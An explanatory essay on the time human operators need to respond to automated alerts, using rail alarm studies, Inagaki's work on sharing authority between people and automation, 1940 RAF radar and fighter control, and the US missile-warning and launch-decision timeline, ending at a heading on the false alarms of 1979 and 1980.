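# How Much Lead Time Human Operators Need Before Acting on Automated Alerts

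## What uses up the time between an alarm and a human action

An alarm helps only if the person who receives it still has time to act. Delivering the warning, thinking about it, and waiting for machinery to carry out the decision each use up some of the time between the first sign of danger and the harm. Human factors engineers, who study how people and machines work together, have measured these delays in control rooms, cockpits and cars. Air forces, nuclear regulators, stock exchanges and, most recently, companies that run AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) have had to work out how much time a person needs and where that time can come from.

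### The arithmetic

Warning time, W, is the time from first detection of a danger to the harm it would cause. The person gets only part of it. Reporting delay, d, runs from detection until a usable alert reaches whoever must act. Execution time, e, runs from that person's order until the order takes effect. Lead time, L, is what remains for the person:

L = W − d − e

Required time, H, is the time a person needs to notice an alert, understand it and decide what to do. H means little without a percentile, such as the time within which 95 people in 100 respond. The margin is lead time minus required time, L − H. If the margin is negative, the person cannot prevent the harm.

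A tank with 100 litres of room left and water entering at 10 litres a minute will overflow in 10 minutes. Suppose the alert takes 1 minute to reach an operator, the operator needs 5 minutes, and the inlet valve takes 2 minutes to shut, with water entering at the full rate until it does.

| Minutes | Inflow of 10 litres a minute | Inflow of 20 litres a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Warning time (W) | 10 | 5 |
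| Reporting delay (d) | 1 | 1 |
| Execution time (e) | 2 | 2 |
| Lead time (L) | 7 | 2 |
| Required time (H) | 5 | 5 |
| Margin (L − H) | 2 | −3 |

Doubling the inflow halves the warning time but cuts the lead time by more than two thirds, because the alert and the valve still take as long. The margin falls to zero at 12.5 litres a minute, well before the inflow doubles.

The warning time for an approaching object is its distance divided by its speed. An aircraft detected 100 kilometres away and flying at 400 kilometres an hour arrives in 15 minutes. If no aircraft of its kind can fly faster, 15 minutes is also the travel-time bound, which is the shortest possible warning time given a danger's distance and top speed.

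Analysts of fires in nuclear plants do the same calculation but arrange the terms differently. They use a "time window" that covers both diagnosis and execution, according to Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents*, so it corresponds to L + e here. In its 2012 guidance on human reliability in plant fires, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tells analysts to add diagnosis time to execution time, including the walk to the equipment, and compare the total with the time available. If the total is larger, the analyst must set the probability of human failure to 1.0, however good the crew is.

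### Eighteen seconds at Ladbroke Grove

The four parts of required time are noticing, understanding, deciding and moving. Moving means reaching for a control or walking to it. It counts towards H until the order goes out, and any time after that is execution time. The four parts differ greatly in length, as the study of one rail accident shows.

On 5 October 1999 a commuter train leaving Paddington station in London passed a red signal and hit an incoming high-speed train at Ladbroke Grove at a combined speed of 130 miles an hour, killing 31 people. The signaller responsible for that stretch of track took about 18 seconds to respond to the first alarm, and Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, criticised him for it. Stanton and Baber (2008), in *Modelling of human alarm handling response times*, asked whether he could have responded faster. Hearing a tone and pressing a button to cancel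 it might take 3 or 4 seconds, but the signaller had to do much more than that.

According to the workstation log, the first alarm came at 08:08:29 and the collision at 08:08:50, 21 seconds later. An 18-second response left 3 seconds for execution, when the oncoming driver would have had to see a signal change and stop a high-speed train. Cullen conceded that an earlier response "could not have prevented the crash". If he was right, execution alone would have taken nearly all the warning time, and the argument about the signaller's speed was more about blame than prevention.

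For one of their two estimates, Stanton and Baber collected 13 experiments on how people handle alarms (seven from aviation, two from the nuclear industry, four from process control and none from railways) and sorted the results into stages. The shortest times were 1 second to observe the alarm, 1 to acknowledge it, 2 to analyse it, 6 to investigate the cause and 7 to correct the problem, for a total of 17 seconds. The longest times totalled 90 seconds. Stanton and Baber calculated each stage's time by subtracting the time for the stages before it, so the 17-second total is just the fastest completed response in the collection, a mean of 17.12 seconds from a single experiment. Most of the completed responses took between 20 and 60 seconds.

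The other estimate used critical path analysis, a project-planning method that finds the longest chain of tasks that must follow one another. Stanton and Baber listed the signaller's tasks and assigned each to sight, hearing, thought, hands or speech. Two visual tasks had to go in sequence, since nobody can look at two screens at once, whereas hearing a tone could overlap with watching a display. They then took durations from research on computer use, choosing the shortest they could find: 0.3 seconds to hear the tone, for example, and 2.3 to search a screen for something new. The longest chain had 18 tasks and came to 18.6 seconds, which they rounded to 19. Grouped under the four parts of required time, it looks like this:

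| Part | What the signaller does | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Hears the tone, searches the alarm screen, reads the message | 2.9 |
| Understanding | Finds the train, watches whether it stops, checks a further alarm, looks for a conflicting train | 11.5 |
| Deciding | Plans to turn a signal to red | 1.0 |
| Moving | Finds the signal on the display, moves the cursor, presses the button | 3.1 |

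(The rows add up to 18.5 because the published running total contains a slip of a tenth of a second.)

Understanding takes more than half the time, partly because the signaller checks twice. He had reason to check, because in his earlier cases, every train that passed a red signal had stopped within the safe overlap beyond it. He told the inquiry that he had expected this one to do the same. Typically only 1% of alarms required action from a signaller. All four categories of alarm made the same "tweet", and according to *Alarm Management Strategies on Ships Bridges and Railway Control Rooms*, some signalling alarms before the inquiry went off up to 60 times an hour. Stanton and Baber cited laboratory work in which people responded considerably more slowly when few alarms were genuine, particularly when fewer than one in four were. Designers can therefore shorten the time operators need by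 getting rid of false alarms.

The closeness of the modelled times, 17 and 19 seconds, to the actual 18 probably shouldn't be given much weight. The modellers knew the answer beforehand, and a second version of the critical path, in which the signaller sends a stop message before changing the signal, came to 24 seconds. Their preference for the faster version was defensible, since there was no evidence that he had sent such a message to the commuter train. They also left open whether the models would do as well in another industry. The rough size of the answer is more reliable. Even with the fastest published time for every step, a response that includes understanding the situation takes about 20 seconds, several times longer than silencing a tone.

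### Planning for the slow responder

Both models estimate the shortest plausible response time, which is suitable for judging whether a signaller was too slow but not for designing a system. Suppose an operator has exactly five minutes to stop the tank from overflowing. If five minutes is the median response time, half the operators will be too slow. If it is the 95th percentile, one in twenty will be. Planning for the mean has much the same problem as planning for the median, since a large share of people will always be slower.

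Conditions at the scene can delay even a quick operator. In its 2007 guidance on manual actions during plant fires, the NRC distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. An action is feasible if a crew can demonstrate it within the time available, after the analyst has allowed for uncertainty in that time. A reliable action also needs extra time for whatever the demonstration left out, such as a locked door, a stiff handwheel, smoke, or an operator who is on the far side of the plant when the fire starts. People also differ in strength, memory and sensitivity to time pressure, and a crew needs enough time to recover from a first mistake. The same problem arises in a handoff, the transfer of control from an automated system to a person, because drivers vary widely in how fast they take over.

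Whatever percentile the designer picks, someone will eventually respond later than that. The default action is what the system does when the person has not responded in time. Every system has one, even if nobody chose it. At Ladbroke Grove, the default was that the trains kept running. Designers have to choose the default in advance because there is no time left to choose once the person is clearly late. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes a ground-collision system for combat aircraft whose designers chose its default. The computer gives a "pull-up" warning and does nothing more if the pilot pulls up hard. If the pilot does not respond, it takes control and flies the manoeuvre itself.

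An automatic default has costs as well, and Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, worked them out for a car whose driver has not braked behind a rapidly slowing vehicle. The chance that a warning prevents the accident is a product of three probabilities:

P(computer recognises the danger) × P(computer recognises that the driver is not braking) × P(driver responds to the warning)

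Automatic braking drops the last factor, so it can never prevent fewer accidents than a warning. With made-up values of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.8 for the factors, the warning prevents about 75% of accidents and automatic braking about 94%. Both have the same false-alarm rate, but a needless warning erodes the driver's trust, while needless braking may get the car hit from behind. The computer can reduce false alarms by waiting for more data, but waiting to issue a warning reduces the driver's lead time.

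### Permitting, stopping and repairing

When the automated system itself proposes to act, a person can approve the action beforehand, veto it within a limited time, or repair its effects afterwards. Inagaki uses a ten-level scale of automation, devised by Sheridan and Verplank in 1978, that includes all three. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves. At level 6 it allows a limited time for a veto before acting. From level 7 upwards it acts first and informs the human later, if at all.

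These roles differ greatly in how quickly a person must act. Permission works through an approval gate, which holds an automated action until a person permits it. If nobody answers, nothing happens, so a slow answer only delays the action. That is tolerable unless the delay is itself dangerous, as it would be with an emergency brake. With a veto, the action goes ahead unless someone cancels it. The designer therefore has to insert an imposed delay, a wait before the action takes effect, that is long enough for the alert to arrive, a slow responder to decide and the cancellation to work. On the tank's figures of 1, 5 and 2 minutes, that is at least 8 minutes. Repair requires the least speed, but it suits only harm that someone can undo, and the deadline is when the damage becomes permanent.

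Some systems change the operator's role when time is short. In one mode of Aegis, a naval combat system, weapon delivery is automatic except that an operator has to press the fire button. In its fully automatic mode, the ship defends itself without the operator, who might not finish the required actions in time. The best role can also depend on what is measured. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki simulated an emergency procedure for a ruptured steam-generator tube in a nuclear plant. They found that a veto arrangement gave the shortest expected completion time, while having the automation act first and inform the operator afterwards gave the lightest mental workload.

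Inagaki's rule for time-critical tasks is to give the task to automation when the person cannot respond effectively in the time available, and otherwise to leave it with the person. His main example is an engine failure during take-off. The pilot should normally abort below a critical speed called V1, and should continue from V1 onwards. The pilot has only 1 or 2 seconds to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide and begin to stop. In Inagaki's model, the sensor can give false alerts and the pilot can misread the situation, because a burst tyre or a bird strike may produce similar symptoms. He compared the expected losses and found that the pilot should have authority well below V1, but that the computer should have it very close to V1 if the pilot may hesitate over whether the engine has really failed. Between these speeds, the answer depends on the circumstances.

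A clearer display could instead shorten the time the pilot needs. Pilots have to interpret an "Engine failure" message because it means stop before V1 and go after it, so Inagaki proposed displaying "Go" or "Abort" directly. But Inagaki, Takae and Moray found in experiments that the better display alone did not match the accuracy of shifting authority between pilot and computer.

The rule conflicts with the long-standing principle of human-centred automation that a human must keep final authority. A practical argument for that principle is that computers fail, and watching for their failures gives the operator another task. Inagaki's reply, taken from the engineer William Rouse, is that people most need help when they have the least attention to spare for requesting it. That seems right for the last second before V1. But even when a negative margin means that the person cannot do the job,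 the designer still has to show that the machine can. People also may not accept the arrangement. *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety* (Itoh, Inagaki and Moray, 1999) raises this doubt about automation that takes authority when time is critical.

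## British radar warning and fighter control, 1935 to 1940

In the 1930s, only fighter pilots could stop a bomber. British air defence planners had no machine to take over when people were too slow, so they had to give the pilots more time.

Before radar, Britain's main hope of early detection was the acoustic mirror, a large concrete dish that concentrated the sound of aircraft engines. Even in good conditions the mirrors often picked up aircraft at only about 5 miles, a distance that a bomber flying at 200 miles an hour covers in a minute and a half. On the very best days, listeners and observers might detect a raid 20 miles away. A bomber takes 6 minutes to fly that far, but its sound takes about a minute and a half to arrive, so the listener has about four and a half minutes' warning.

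With so little warning, the Royal Air Force (RAF) had to keep fighters on patrol in the hope of meeting the enemy. In the summer of 1934 the RAF practised defending London against its own bombers, with up to 350 aircraft taking part. The defenders did so badly that the organisers eventually told them beforehand where the bombers would be. Even then, 70% of the bombers reached London without seeing a fighter.

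### The Biggin Hill trials

Robert Watson-Watt's team began experimenting with radar in May 1935 and by the end of July could detect known aircraft at up to 39 miles, according to the Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963). Later equipment reached 100 miles or more. Henry Tizard, the chemist who chaired the government's committee on the science of air defence, worked from an estimate that radar would give fifteen minutes' warning, and proposed trials to find out whether fighters could make use of that warning. Some accounts date the proposal to July 1935, but July 1936 is more likely, because *Information and the Air Defence Revolution, 1917–40* (2007) cites notes of an Air Ministry meeting on 13 July 1936 about experiments Tizard had suggested.

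Tizard, a pilot in the First World War, realised that a fighter would still need guidance to the right place at the right moment. Some senior officers strongly resisted the idea, according to Bournemouth University's *The prototype CH system*. The trials nevertheless began that summer at Biggin Hill, an airfield south of London. Gloster Gauntlet biplanes practised against imaginary raiders, then airliners, then Blenheim light bombers. Controllers worked out each interception with trigonometry and mechanical calculators until the station commander, Eustace Grenfell, lost patience with the machines and directed a perfect interception by eye.

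Tizard then supplied a rule that a controller could apply almost as quickly. Draw a line on the map from the fighter to the bomber. The bomber's course makes an angle with that line, and the controller sends the fighter off at the same angle from the other end. The two courses form the equal sides of an isosceles triangle and meet at its tip. If the line is b miles long and the angle is θ, each aircraft flies

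b ÷ (2 × cos θ) miles

If the aircraft are 40 miles apart and the angle is 60 degrees, each flies 40 miles to the meeting point, which takes 12 minutes at 200 miles an hour. A fighter flying at 250 miles an hour arrives more than two minutes early, which is a useful error. If the bomber turns, the controller measures the new angle and radios a new heading.

By the end of 1936 the controllers achieved interceptions more than 90% of the time, provided they knew the bombers' height and the bombers kept to it. When the bombers changed height, or the fighters arrived below them, the rate fell to about 60%. The triangle does not account for height, so it can bring two aircraft to the same point on the map with thousands of feet between them. The lower rate was probably the better guide to wartime results. In *No 11 Group Instructions to Controllers and Analysis*, the historian Sebastian Cox calls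 height finding the greatest weakness of the coastal radar that Britain used in 1940.

### From the coast to the cockpit

Britain's warning radar was Chain Home, a line of stations with transmitter towers 350 feet high. It supplied information to a reporting and control network now called the Dowding system, after Hugh Dowding, the head of Fighter Command. The command had four regional groups, each divided into sectors. No. 11 Group, under Air Vice-Marshal Keith Park, covered London and the south-east and did most of the fighting.

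A raid first appeared as a spike on a small cathode ray tube at a coastal station. The operator usually measured its range to within a mile or two, but an error in the bearing could misplace the raid by as much as 20 miles, according to the Air Ministry. Operators telephoned their readings to the filter room at Fighter Command's headquarters north of London. There, staff had to decide which of several conflicting reports described the same aircraft. Because the bearings were erratic, they relied on range-cutting, which located a raid at the point where the ranges from two stations crossed. Once they were confident that a cluster of plots was a single formation, they gave it a track number and placed a block on the map.

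Tellers then passed the track by telephone to the groups and sectors, which kept maps of their own areas. The group controller used the map and a board showing the state of every squadron to choose which to send. The sector controller ordered them up and guided them by radio. He tracked them through ground stations that took bearings on a signal each formation transmitted for fifteen seconds every minute.

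Chain Home faced out to sea, so once a raid had crossed the coast, only the Observer Corps could follow it, with binoculars in clear weather and by ear when the aircraft were above cloud. In late August 1940 Park complained that squadrons were missing raids because of cloud and inaccurate sound plotting. He ordered formation leaders to radio the strength, height, course and position of enemy aircraft as soon as they saw them.

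| Step | Who does it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the raid, filter the reports, plot the track in the operations room | Radar station, filter room, tellers and plotters | About 4 minutes in all |
| Choose a squadron | Group controller | Whatever is left |
| Take off | Squadron | 2 minutes from "Stand-By" (pilots in their cockpits), 5 from "Readiness", 20 from "Available" |
| Climb to 20,000 feet | Squadron | 13 minutes in a Spitfire, 16 in a Hurricane |

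The four minutes are Cox's estimate for the whole chain up to the plot on the table. In that time a bomber at 200 miles an hour flies 13 miles, so a controller who treated the plot as its current position would send his fighters to the wrong place. To show how old each report was, the operations rooms used a clock with its face divided into coloured five-minute segments. Plotters put down markers in whatever colour the hand was pointing to. A controller could tell at a glance which tracks were fresh and which were five minutes old, in which case the bomber would have flown nearly 17 miles further. The RAF had used this clock for air defence plotting before radar existed.

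A sector also needed one plot a minute for each raid, according to a review of the August 1937 exercise quoted in DeGering's *Radar Contact*. Controllers using Chain Home data could bring their fighters to within about five miles of the target. According to Radar Pages' *Ground Controlled Intercept*, that was usually close enough on a clear day but useless in bad weather or on a dark night.

The four-minute delay probably grew longer in a mass raid. The chain was sometimes saturated in the late summer of 1940, and the filter room had to ask some stations to stop reporting. Scientists attached to Fighter Command tested operators, tellers and plotters to find the weakest links. They recommended simpler reporting for heavy traffic and moving the filtering to the groups. Dowding resisted the move, and according to The Gazette the change came only at the end of 1940, after the daylight battle.

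### The bomber time budget

If radar detects bombers 100 miles from their target, and they fly at 200 miles an hour, they arrive in 30 minutes. The Heinkel He 111, a standard German bomber, already cruised at 214 miles an hour by 1937, according to Invention & Technology's *Radar Saves The Day*, which would cut the time to 28 minutes. The table below also uses Cox's lower figure of about 20 minutes, the warning that a radar on the Kent coast gave of a raid building up over the Pas de Calais. The table assumes that the squadrons start at Readiness.

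| Minutes | Spitfire, 30-minute warning | Hurricane, 30-minute warning | Spitfire, 20-minute warning | Hurricane, 20-minute warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning time (W) | 30 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Reporting delay (d) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Take-off | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Climb to 20,000 feet | 13 | 16 | 13 | 16 |
| Lead time (L) | 8 | 5 | −2 | −5 |

(Take-off and climb together make up the execution time, e.)

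With half an hour's warning, the group controller has 5 to 8 minutes to understand the raid and choose his squadrons. With 20 minutes' warning, even an immediate order is too late. Holding a squadron at Stand-By saves 3 minutes, which gives the Spitfires a minute to spare but leaves the Hurricanes 2 minutes short. In practice the position was a little better, because the bombers rarely flew above 16,000 feet by day. Park normally sent the Hurricanes against them and used some of his Spitfires against the fighters higher up.

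The climb times come from an instruction that Park sent to his controllers on 14 October 1940. They are for "a good average Squadron", so some squadrons took longer. Two squadrons climbing together needed 10 to 12% more time, and three needed 15 to 18% more. For a pair of Hurricane squadrons, the extra climb takes up roughly 2 minutes of the 5-minute lead time.

By these figures, a Spitfire squadron at Readiness needed 22 minutes from first detection, even if the controller decided instantly. Radar therefore had to detect a 200-mile-an-hour raid at least 73 miles from its target. Tizard's 15 minutes would have been 7 minutes too short. Each extra 10 miles of detection range gave the defenders 3 more minutes, which is why the RAF built the stations at the coast and why North American planners later put radar lines in the Arctic.

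Low-flying raids gave much less warning. Minelaying aircraft over the Thames estuary always flew below 2,000 feet and usually left only fragmentary tracks, according to the Air Ministry. In 1939 the RAF began adding Chain Home Low stations, which swept a narrow beam round like a searchlight. The RAF Museum's *RADAR* says they could detect aircraft at 500 feet from up to 110 miles away, but the curve of the Earth makes that doubtful as a normal range. Under ordinary conditions, the maximum range is the sum of the horizon distances of the radar and the aircraft, each of which, in miles, is roughly the square root of twice the height in feet. For an aerial on a 200-foot tower and an aircraft at 500 feet, those distances are 20 and 32 miles, or about 52 in all.

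Detecting a low raid at 50 miles gives 15 minutes' warning. Reporting and take-off use 9 of them. Fighters need to climb only to 5,000 feet to meet the raid, rather than 20,000. At a Spitfire's average rate, the 5,000-foot climb takes about 3 minutes, which leaves the controller 3 minutes. If the raid is not detected until it is 20 miles away, the bombs fall 6 minutes later, while a squadron at Readiness is still on the ground.

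### Waiting and scrambling

A controller with a few minutes to spare could wait for more plots before sending fighters up. At one plot a minute, three more plots would give him a better idea of the raid's course and perhaps its size, but his fighters would lose three minutes of climbing time. He had good reason to want more plots, because radar estimates of a raid's size could be far too low. On 15 August 1940, according to DeGering, radar operators in the north estimated an incoming raid at about 30 aircraft, and the pilots who met it found well over 100.

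Scrambling at once also carried a risk, because fighters soon had to land for fuel. In mid-September Park complained to his controllers that high-flying German fighters were drawing up nearly all his squadrons too early. The bombers arrived about 45 minutes later, when many of the British fighters were on the ground refuelling. In the same instruction, which Cox reprints, he also criticised controllers for being slow to assign squadrons to a raid even after the squadrons had reached their height and joined up. He wanted several pairs of Spitfire squadrons to meet the high fighters, while Hurricanes gathered further back and other squadrons waited for the second or third wave, which normally contained the bombers.

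The RAF's best-known argument over tactics was partly about warning time. The neighbouring No. 12 Group favoured the "Big Wing", in which up to five squadrons fought together. Park had used wings over Dunkirk and was willing to try three squadrons when he had time. He had largely given them up by late September, because even a little cloud meant that a wing took five to fifteen minutes to get into formation, and radar was now giving shorter warning than in midsummer. Cox thinks the larger formation had real merit against the mass raids on London in mid-September, if properly controlled, but little against October's hit-and-run raids. In the latter part of October, the wing went into Park's area ten times, made contact once and shot down one fighter.

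Fighters also lost time climbing higher than ordered. Nobody wanted to fight from below, so when Group ordered a squadron to 16,000 feet, the sector controller added one or two thousand feet and the squadron added another two thousand. The added height put the fighters above the bombers they were supposed to stop. Many bomber formations got through below 15,000 feet, and Park wrote on 7 September that most were meeting British fighters only on their way home.

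By October he still wanted squadrons to assemble at height before they engaged, but if waiting for that would let bombers reach a target unopposed, controllers were to send the squadrons in anyway. To get better information sooner, he also sent Spitfires to find and shadow German formations and radio back their height and composition. In the first ten days German fighters attacked these scouts seven times and shot down four of the pilots.

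### Radar and the reporting system

Two other radar warnings suggest that detection alone would not have won the Battle of Britain, though popular accounts often credit radar with the victory. In December 1939 a German radar picked up British bombers an hour from their target near Heligoland, but its operators had no means of telling the fighter pilots. Fewer than half of the 100 or more German fighters sent up found the bombers. At Pearl Harbor in December 1941, American radar operators detected the Japanese aircraft about an hour out and telephoned a report. The officer who took the call assumed that the aircraft were American bombers due that morning, and passed nothing on. Both sets of defenders started with at least twice the warning time that Park usually had, but lost it because the warnings did not reach the pilots in time.

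*Information and the Air Defence Revolution* treats the handling of information as the key to Britain's success and traces this approach to the First World War. By the end of that war, London had a central plotting table linked by telephone to 25 control rooms. Watson-Watt seems to have thought about radar similarly. In 1937 he set up a group to work on reporting as part of a whole new air defence system, according to Radar Pages' *Radar Personalities*.

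Still, the reporting system also depended on radar. The RAF failed to defend London in the 1934 exercises even though versions of the plotting table had existed for nearly twenty years. If bombers were detected only 5 or even 20 miles away, no telephone network could have got a fighter to 20,000 feet in time. This supports the view of the German fighter commander Adolf Galland, whom DeGering quotes, that the British advantage was "radar and fighter control" together.

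It is harder to establish how well the combination worked. Wartime official accounts put interception rates at around 90%, against 30 to 50% before the system existed. Park's figures for 6 September are much lower. On one occasion 7 of 18 squadrons engaged the enemy, and on another 7 of 17 did, or about 40% overall. The two sets of figures may count different things, since a raid can be intercepted even if most of the squadrons sent against it miss. Park was also writing to complain, so he may have picked unusually bad examples. But he was writing for his own controllers, who knew what had happened, and a wartime government had a strong reason to publicise the higher figure.

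October 1940 offers a rough test of both explanations. Radar and the reporting network were still working, but the Germans had switched their daylight attacks to fast, high-flying fighters, some carrying bombs. These could reach London within 20 minutes of the first radar plot and sometimes bombed it after 17. A Spitfire needed 27 minutes to climb to 30,000 feet, so execution time alone exceeded the warning time. Park concluded that only squadrons already in the air, plus one or two at Stand-By, could intercept the raiders before they reached London.

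He therefore began keeping a squadron on patrol at 15,000 feet, where it had already made much of the climb but could still conserve oxygen. On 24 October his headquarters ordered continuous patrols by pairs of squadrons in clear weather. Cox calls these patrols the antithesis of a system built to keep fighters on the ground until radar found a threat. They tired the pilots, wore out aircraft and burned fuel whether or not the enemy came. Park's headquarters accepted the extra flying hours because, against these raids, patrolling lost fewer lives than intercepting from the ground.

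## Missile warning and the decision to launch

North American planners in the 1950s expected bombers several times faster than the ones Park had to stop in 1940, but they could put radar across Canada. That distance gave them about two hours' warning of aircraft and a quarter of an hour's warning of ballistic missiles. From the late 1970s, US war plans also allowed a president to order a launch that nobody could call back during an incoming missile's half-hour flight.

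### From two hours to fifteen minutes

President Eisenhower approved the Distant Early Warning (DEW) Line in February 1954. Its planners wanted at least two hours' warning of an attack by supersonic bombers, according to *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975). The 57 main sites ran across the Arctic along the 69th parallel, about 50 miles apart.

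Philadelphia, at 40 degrees north, is some 2,000 miles south of that line, since a degree of latitude is about 69 miles. The main radar could detect an aircraft up to 184 miles beyond the line. A bomber flying at 1,000 miles an hour would take 2 hours and 11 minutes to cover the whole distance. If the same radar had been in Philadelphia, it would have given 11 minutes' warning.

A more powerful radar at home would have helped only a little, because radar could not detect aircraft below the horizon. By the square-root rule for radar horizons, an aircraft at 45,000 feet is hidden beyond about 300 miles, and one at 2,000 feet beyond about 63 miles. Even on the DEW Line, the main radar performed poorly at low altitude, so the Air Force added a second type to fill the gaps.

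Reports from the Arctic still had to reach the Colorado headquarters of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command. At first up to 98% of the line's messages arrived garbled, and engineers did not fix this until the end of 1958. In a test that year, bombers and tankers crossed the line 73 times. The search radars detected every flight, the stations reported 72, and headquarters properly received 71.

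The automatic alarms did much worse. The search radar's alarm went off about 9,750 times during the test, and operators judged only 14% of those alarms genuine. According to evidence that Stanton and Baber cited, a share that low is enough to slow people's responses. The low-altitude radar sometimes gave four false alarms a minute, and its operators lost confidence in it.

The Air Force took over the finished Distant Early Warning (DEW) Line in August 1957. Two months later the Soviet Union launched Sputnik on a rocket that could also have carried a warhead to America. The Air Force had shelved a plan for missile-warning radar in 1955, when the estimate for three sites came to $1.3 billion. Within weeks of Sputnik, it revived the plan as the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS).

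Planners estimated that a Soviet missile would take 33 to 46 minutes to reach the United States, according to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*. A missile that covers 5,000 miles in 33 minutes averages about 9,000 miles an hour. At that speed, an extra 10 miles of detection range adds 4 seconds of warning, compared with 36 seconds against a 1,000-mile-an-hour bomber and 3 minutes in 1940.

Missiles do have one weakness as far as radar is concerned, which is that they fly so high. For an object at height h above an Earth of radius R, the line of sight to the horizon is

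√(h² + 2Rh)

Because the Earth's radius is 3,960 miles, a missile 600 miles up is above the horizon of any radar within about 2,260 miles. Radars with a range of about 3,000 miles at three sites, in Greenland, Alaska and northern England, could therefore watch most of the Soviet Union's likely missile routes.

The large radars at the first two sites each projected two flat fans of radio energy, one above the other, and fixed a missile's position as it climbed through each fan. The missile then coasted along a predictable arc, so a computer could work out where it would land to within about 300 miles. Ray gives a planned warning time of 15 minutes at worst and 37 at best. Britain, much closer to Soviet launch sites, would get only four minutes' warning of the intermediate-range missiles aimed at it.

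The planners expected 15 minutes to be enough for fighters and bombers to take off and scatter to other bases, for civilians to take cover, and for the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the US bombers and land-based missiles, to begin its retaliation. This was ambitious, but realistic for the bombers. In the early 1960s SAC could get its entire alert force into the air in as little as 11 minutes, according to Wainstein and colleagues, although at normal readiness only 14% of those aircraft could leave within the first 8 minutes.

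SAC could send up bombers on a doubtful warning and recall them if it proved false, but it could not recall a missile. Missile crews could respond to a warning by advancing their countdowns and then holding. Many planners also expected the new missiles to survive an attack and be launched in retaliation afterwards. So commanders first used the 15 minutes mostly for steps they could reverse.

On 5 October 1960, days after the Greenland radar site began operating, the rising moon set off the highest alarm level at NORAD. The moon crossed the lower radar fan and, 20 minutes later, the upper one. The computer predicted no impact points, so the staff treated the alarm as false.

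### Blair's launch timeline

By the early 1970s the United States was using infrared satellites that could detect the hot exhaust of rising missiles. They gave 25 to 30 minutes' warning, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). That is close to the missile's flight time, which is the most warning any sensor could give. If a satellite detects a missile a minute after launch, a better sensor can add at most one minute. Any further lead time has to come from faster reporting or faster execution.

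Later in the decade, US war planning came to include the option to launch under attack, which means firing land-based missiles after Russian missiles have taken off but before they destroy their targets. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, described what would happen during the half hour in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019).

| Minutes after Russian launch | What happens |
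|---|---|
| 1 | A US satellite detects the missile's exhaust |
| By 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in a threat to North America |
| 4 to 9 | If confidence is medium or high, staff notify the president and call advisers |
| 9 to 10 | The head of US Strategic Command, SAC's successor, briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10 to 15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight, and the warning teams confirm the attack |
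| 10 to 17 | The president deliberates |
| 17 to 17.5 | The president gives an order, and the Pentagon checks the president's identity |
| 18 to 20 | The Pentagon sends the launch order |
| 20 to 22 | Crews authenticate the order, then target and unlock their missiles |
| 22 to 27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27 to 30 | Russian warheads begin to detonate |

The warning time, measured to the first detonation, is 26 minutes. Reporting, which ends with the briefing, takes 9 minutes, and execution, from the order until the last missile has left its silo, takes 10. That leaves the president a lead time of 7 minutes to decide. If the decision takes a minute longer, the last missiles may still be in their silos when the warheads arrive.

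Other estimates are shorter. Lewis's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, a timeline published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), gives the president "at best 2-3 minutes" to decide. The US Congressional Research Service estimates less than 10 minutes. Robert Gates, who worked on President Carter's National Security Council staff, wrote that the president would have three to seven minutes.

These figures probably differ mainly because the sources start the president's time at different points. Lewis subtracts the time needed to establish that an attack is under way, including ruling out a false alarm. Blair assumes that the briefing begins on the basis of satellite evidence and that radars confirm the attack while the president is already deciding. On Blair's schedule, a president who waited for the radars to finish at minute 15 would have 2 minutes left. Counting the briefing as part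 of the decision gives the president 8 minutes, so the Congressional Research Service's figure works as an upper limit for either version.

Nobody has measured how much time this decision requires, and it is hard to see how anyone could. A president who has practised with the options might choose within 7 minutes, while one woken at night might still be trying to understand the briefing. Blair notes that senior advisers sometimes fail to join the call in time, both in exercises and real events. Those who join speak only if the president asks for their views.

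His schedule also assumes a missile launched from Russia. In the late 1960s, a radar system built to detect missiles from submarines off the American coast gave 3 to 7 minutes' warning. Even with 7 minutes, the same reporting and execution times would leave a lead time of minus 12 minutes. Blair expects stealthy cruise missiles launched from submarines to go undetected until they explode.

### Fast warning and certain warning

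Confirmation from a second kind of sensor makes a warning more certain, but on Blair's timeline it takes another 9 to 14 minutes, because satellites detect the missile at minute 1 and radars don't detect it until minutes 10 to 15. How long commanders should wait depends on what they will do with the warning.

A 2011 US Strategic Command instruction, examined in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026), set different rules for different users. Theatre warning is for forces stationed near a conflict, who may have only a few minutes before a short-range missile lands. Their commanders chose what the instruction calls "assured" warning, which means reporting as fast as possible and accepting more false reports. Much of its purpose is passive defence, such as taking shelter, so interrupting work for a false report does less harm than a late warning, which can lead to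 deaths.

Strategic warning goes to the president and others who may have to decide on nuclear retaliation. Strategic Command wanted it to be timely and "unambiguous", and wanted both infrared satellites and radar to cover the likely launch areas. But the instruction states that the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated".

In peacetime, theatre operators had to take two separate actions to release a missile report, such as pressing the release button twice. In a crisis or war, the site commander could reduce this to one. The second action takes very little time and can prevent an accidental release. A commander who removed it would do so just when a false report might do the most harm.

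Hayes acknowledges that the instruction may have been superseded, but he thinks its main design still holds. He makes two criticisms that don't depend on the exact wording. The first is that the theatre and strategic systems share satellites and ground stations, so a fault or misreading could spread from one to the other. The second is that information in a crisis is usually degraded, so a system that relies on unambiguous warning may mislead its users. The second criticism seems stronger, because in Blair's schedule the president is briefed at medium confidence, before any radar has detected a missile.

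### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

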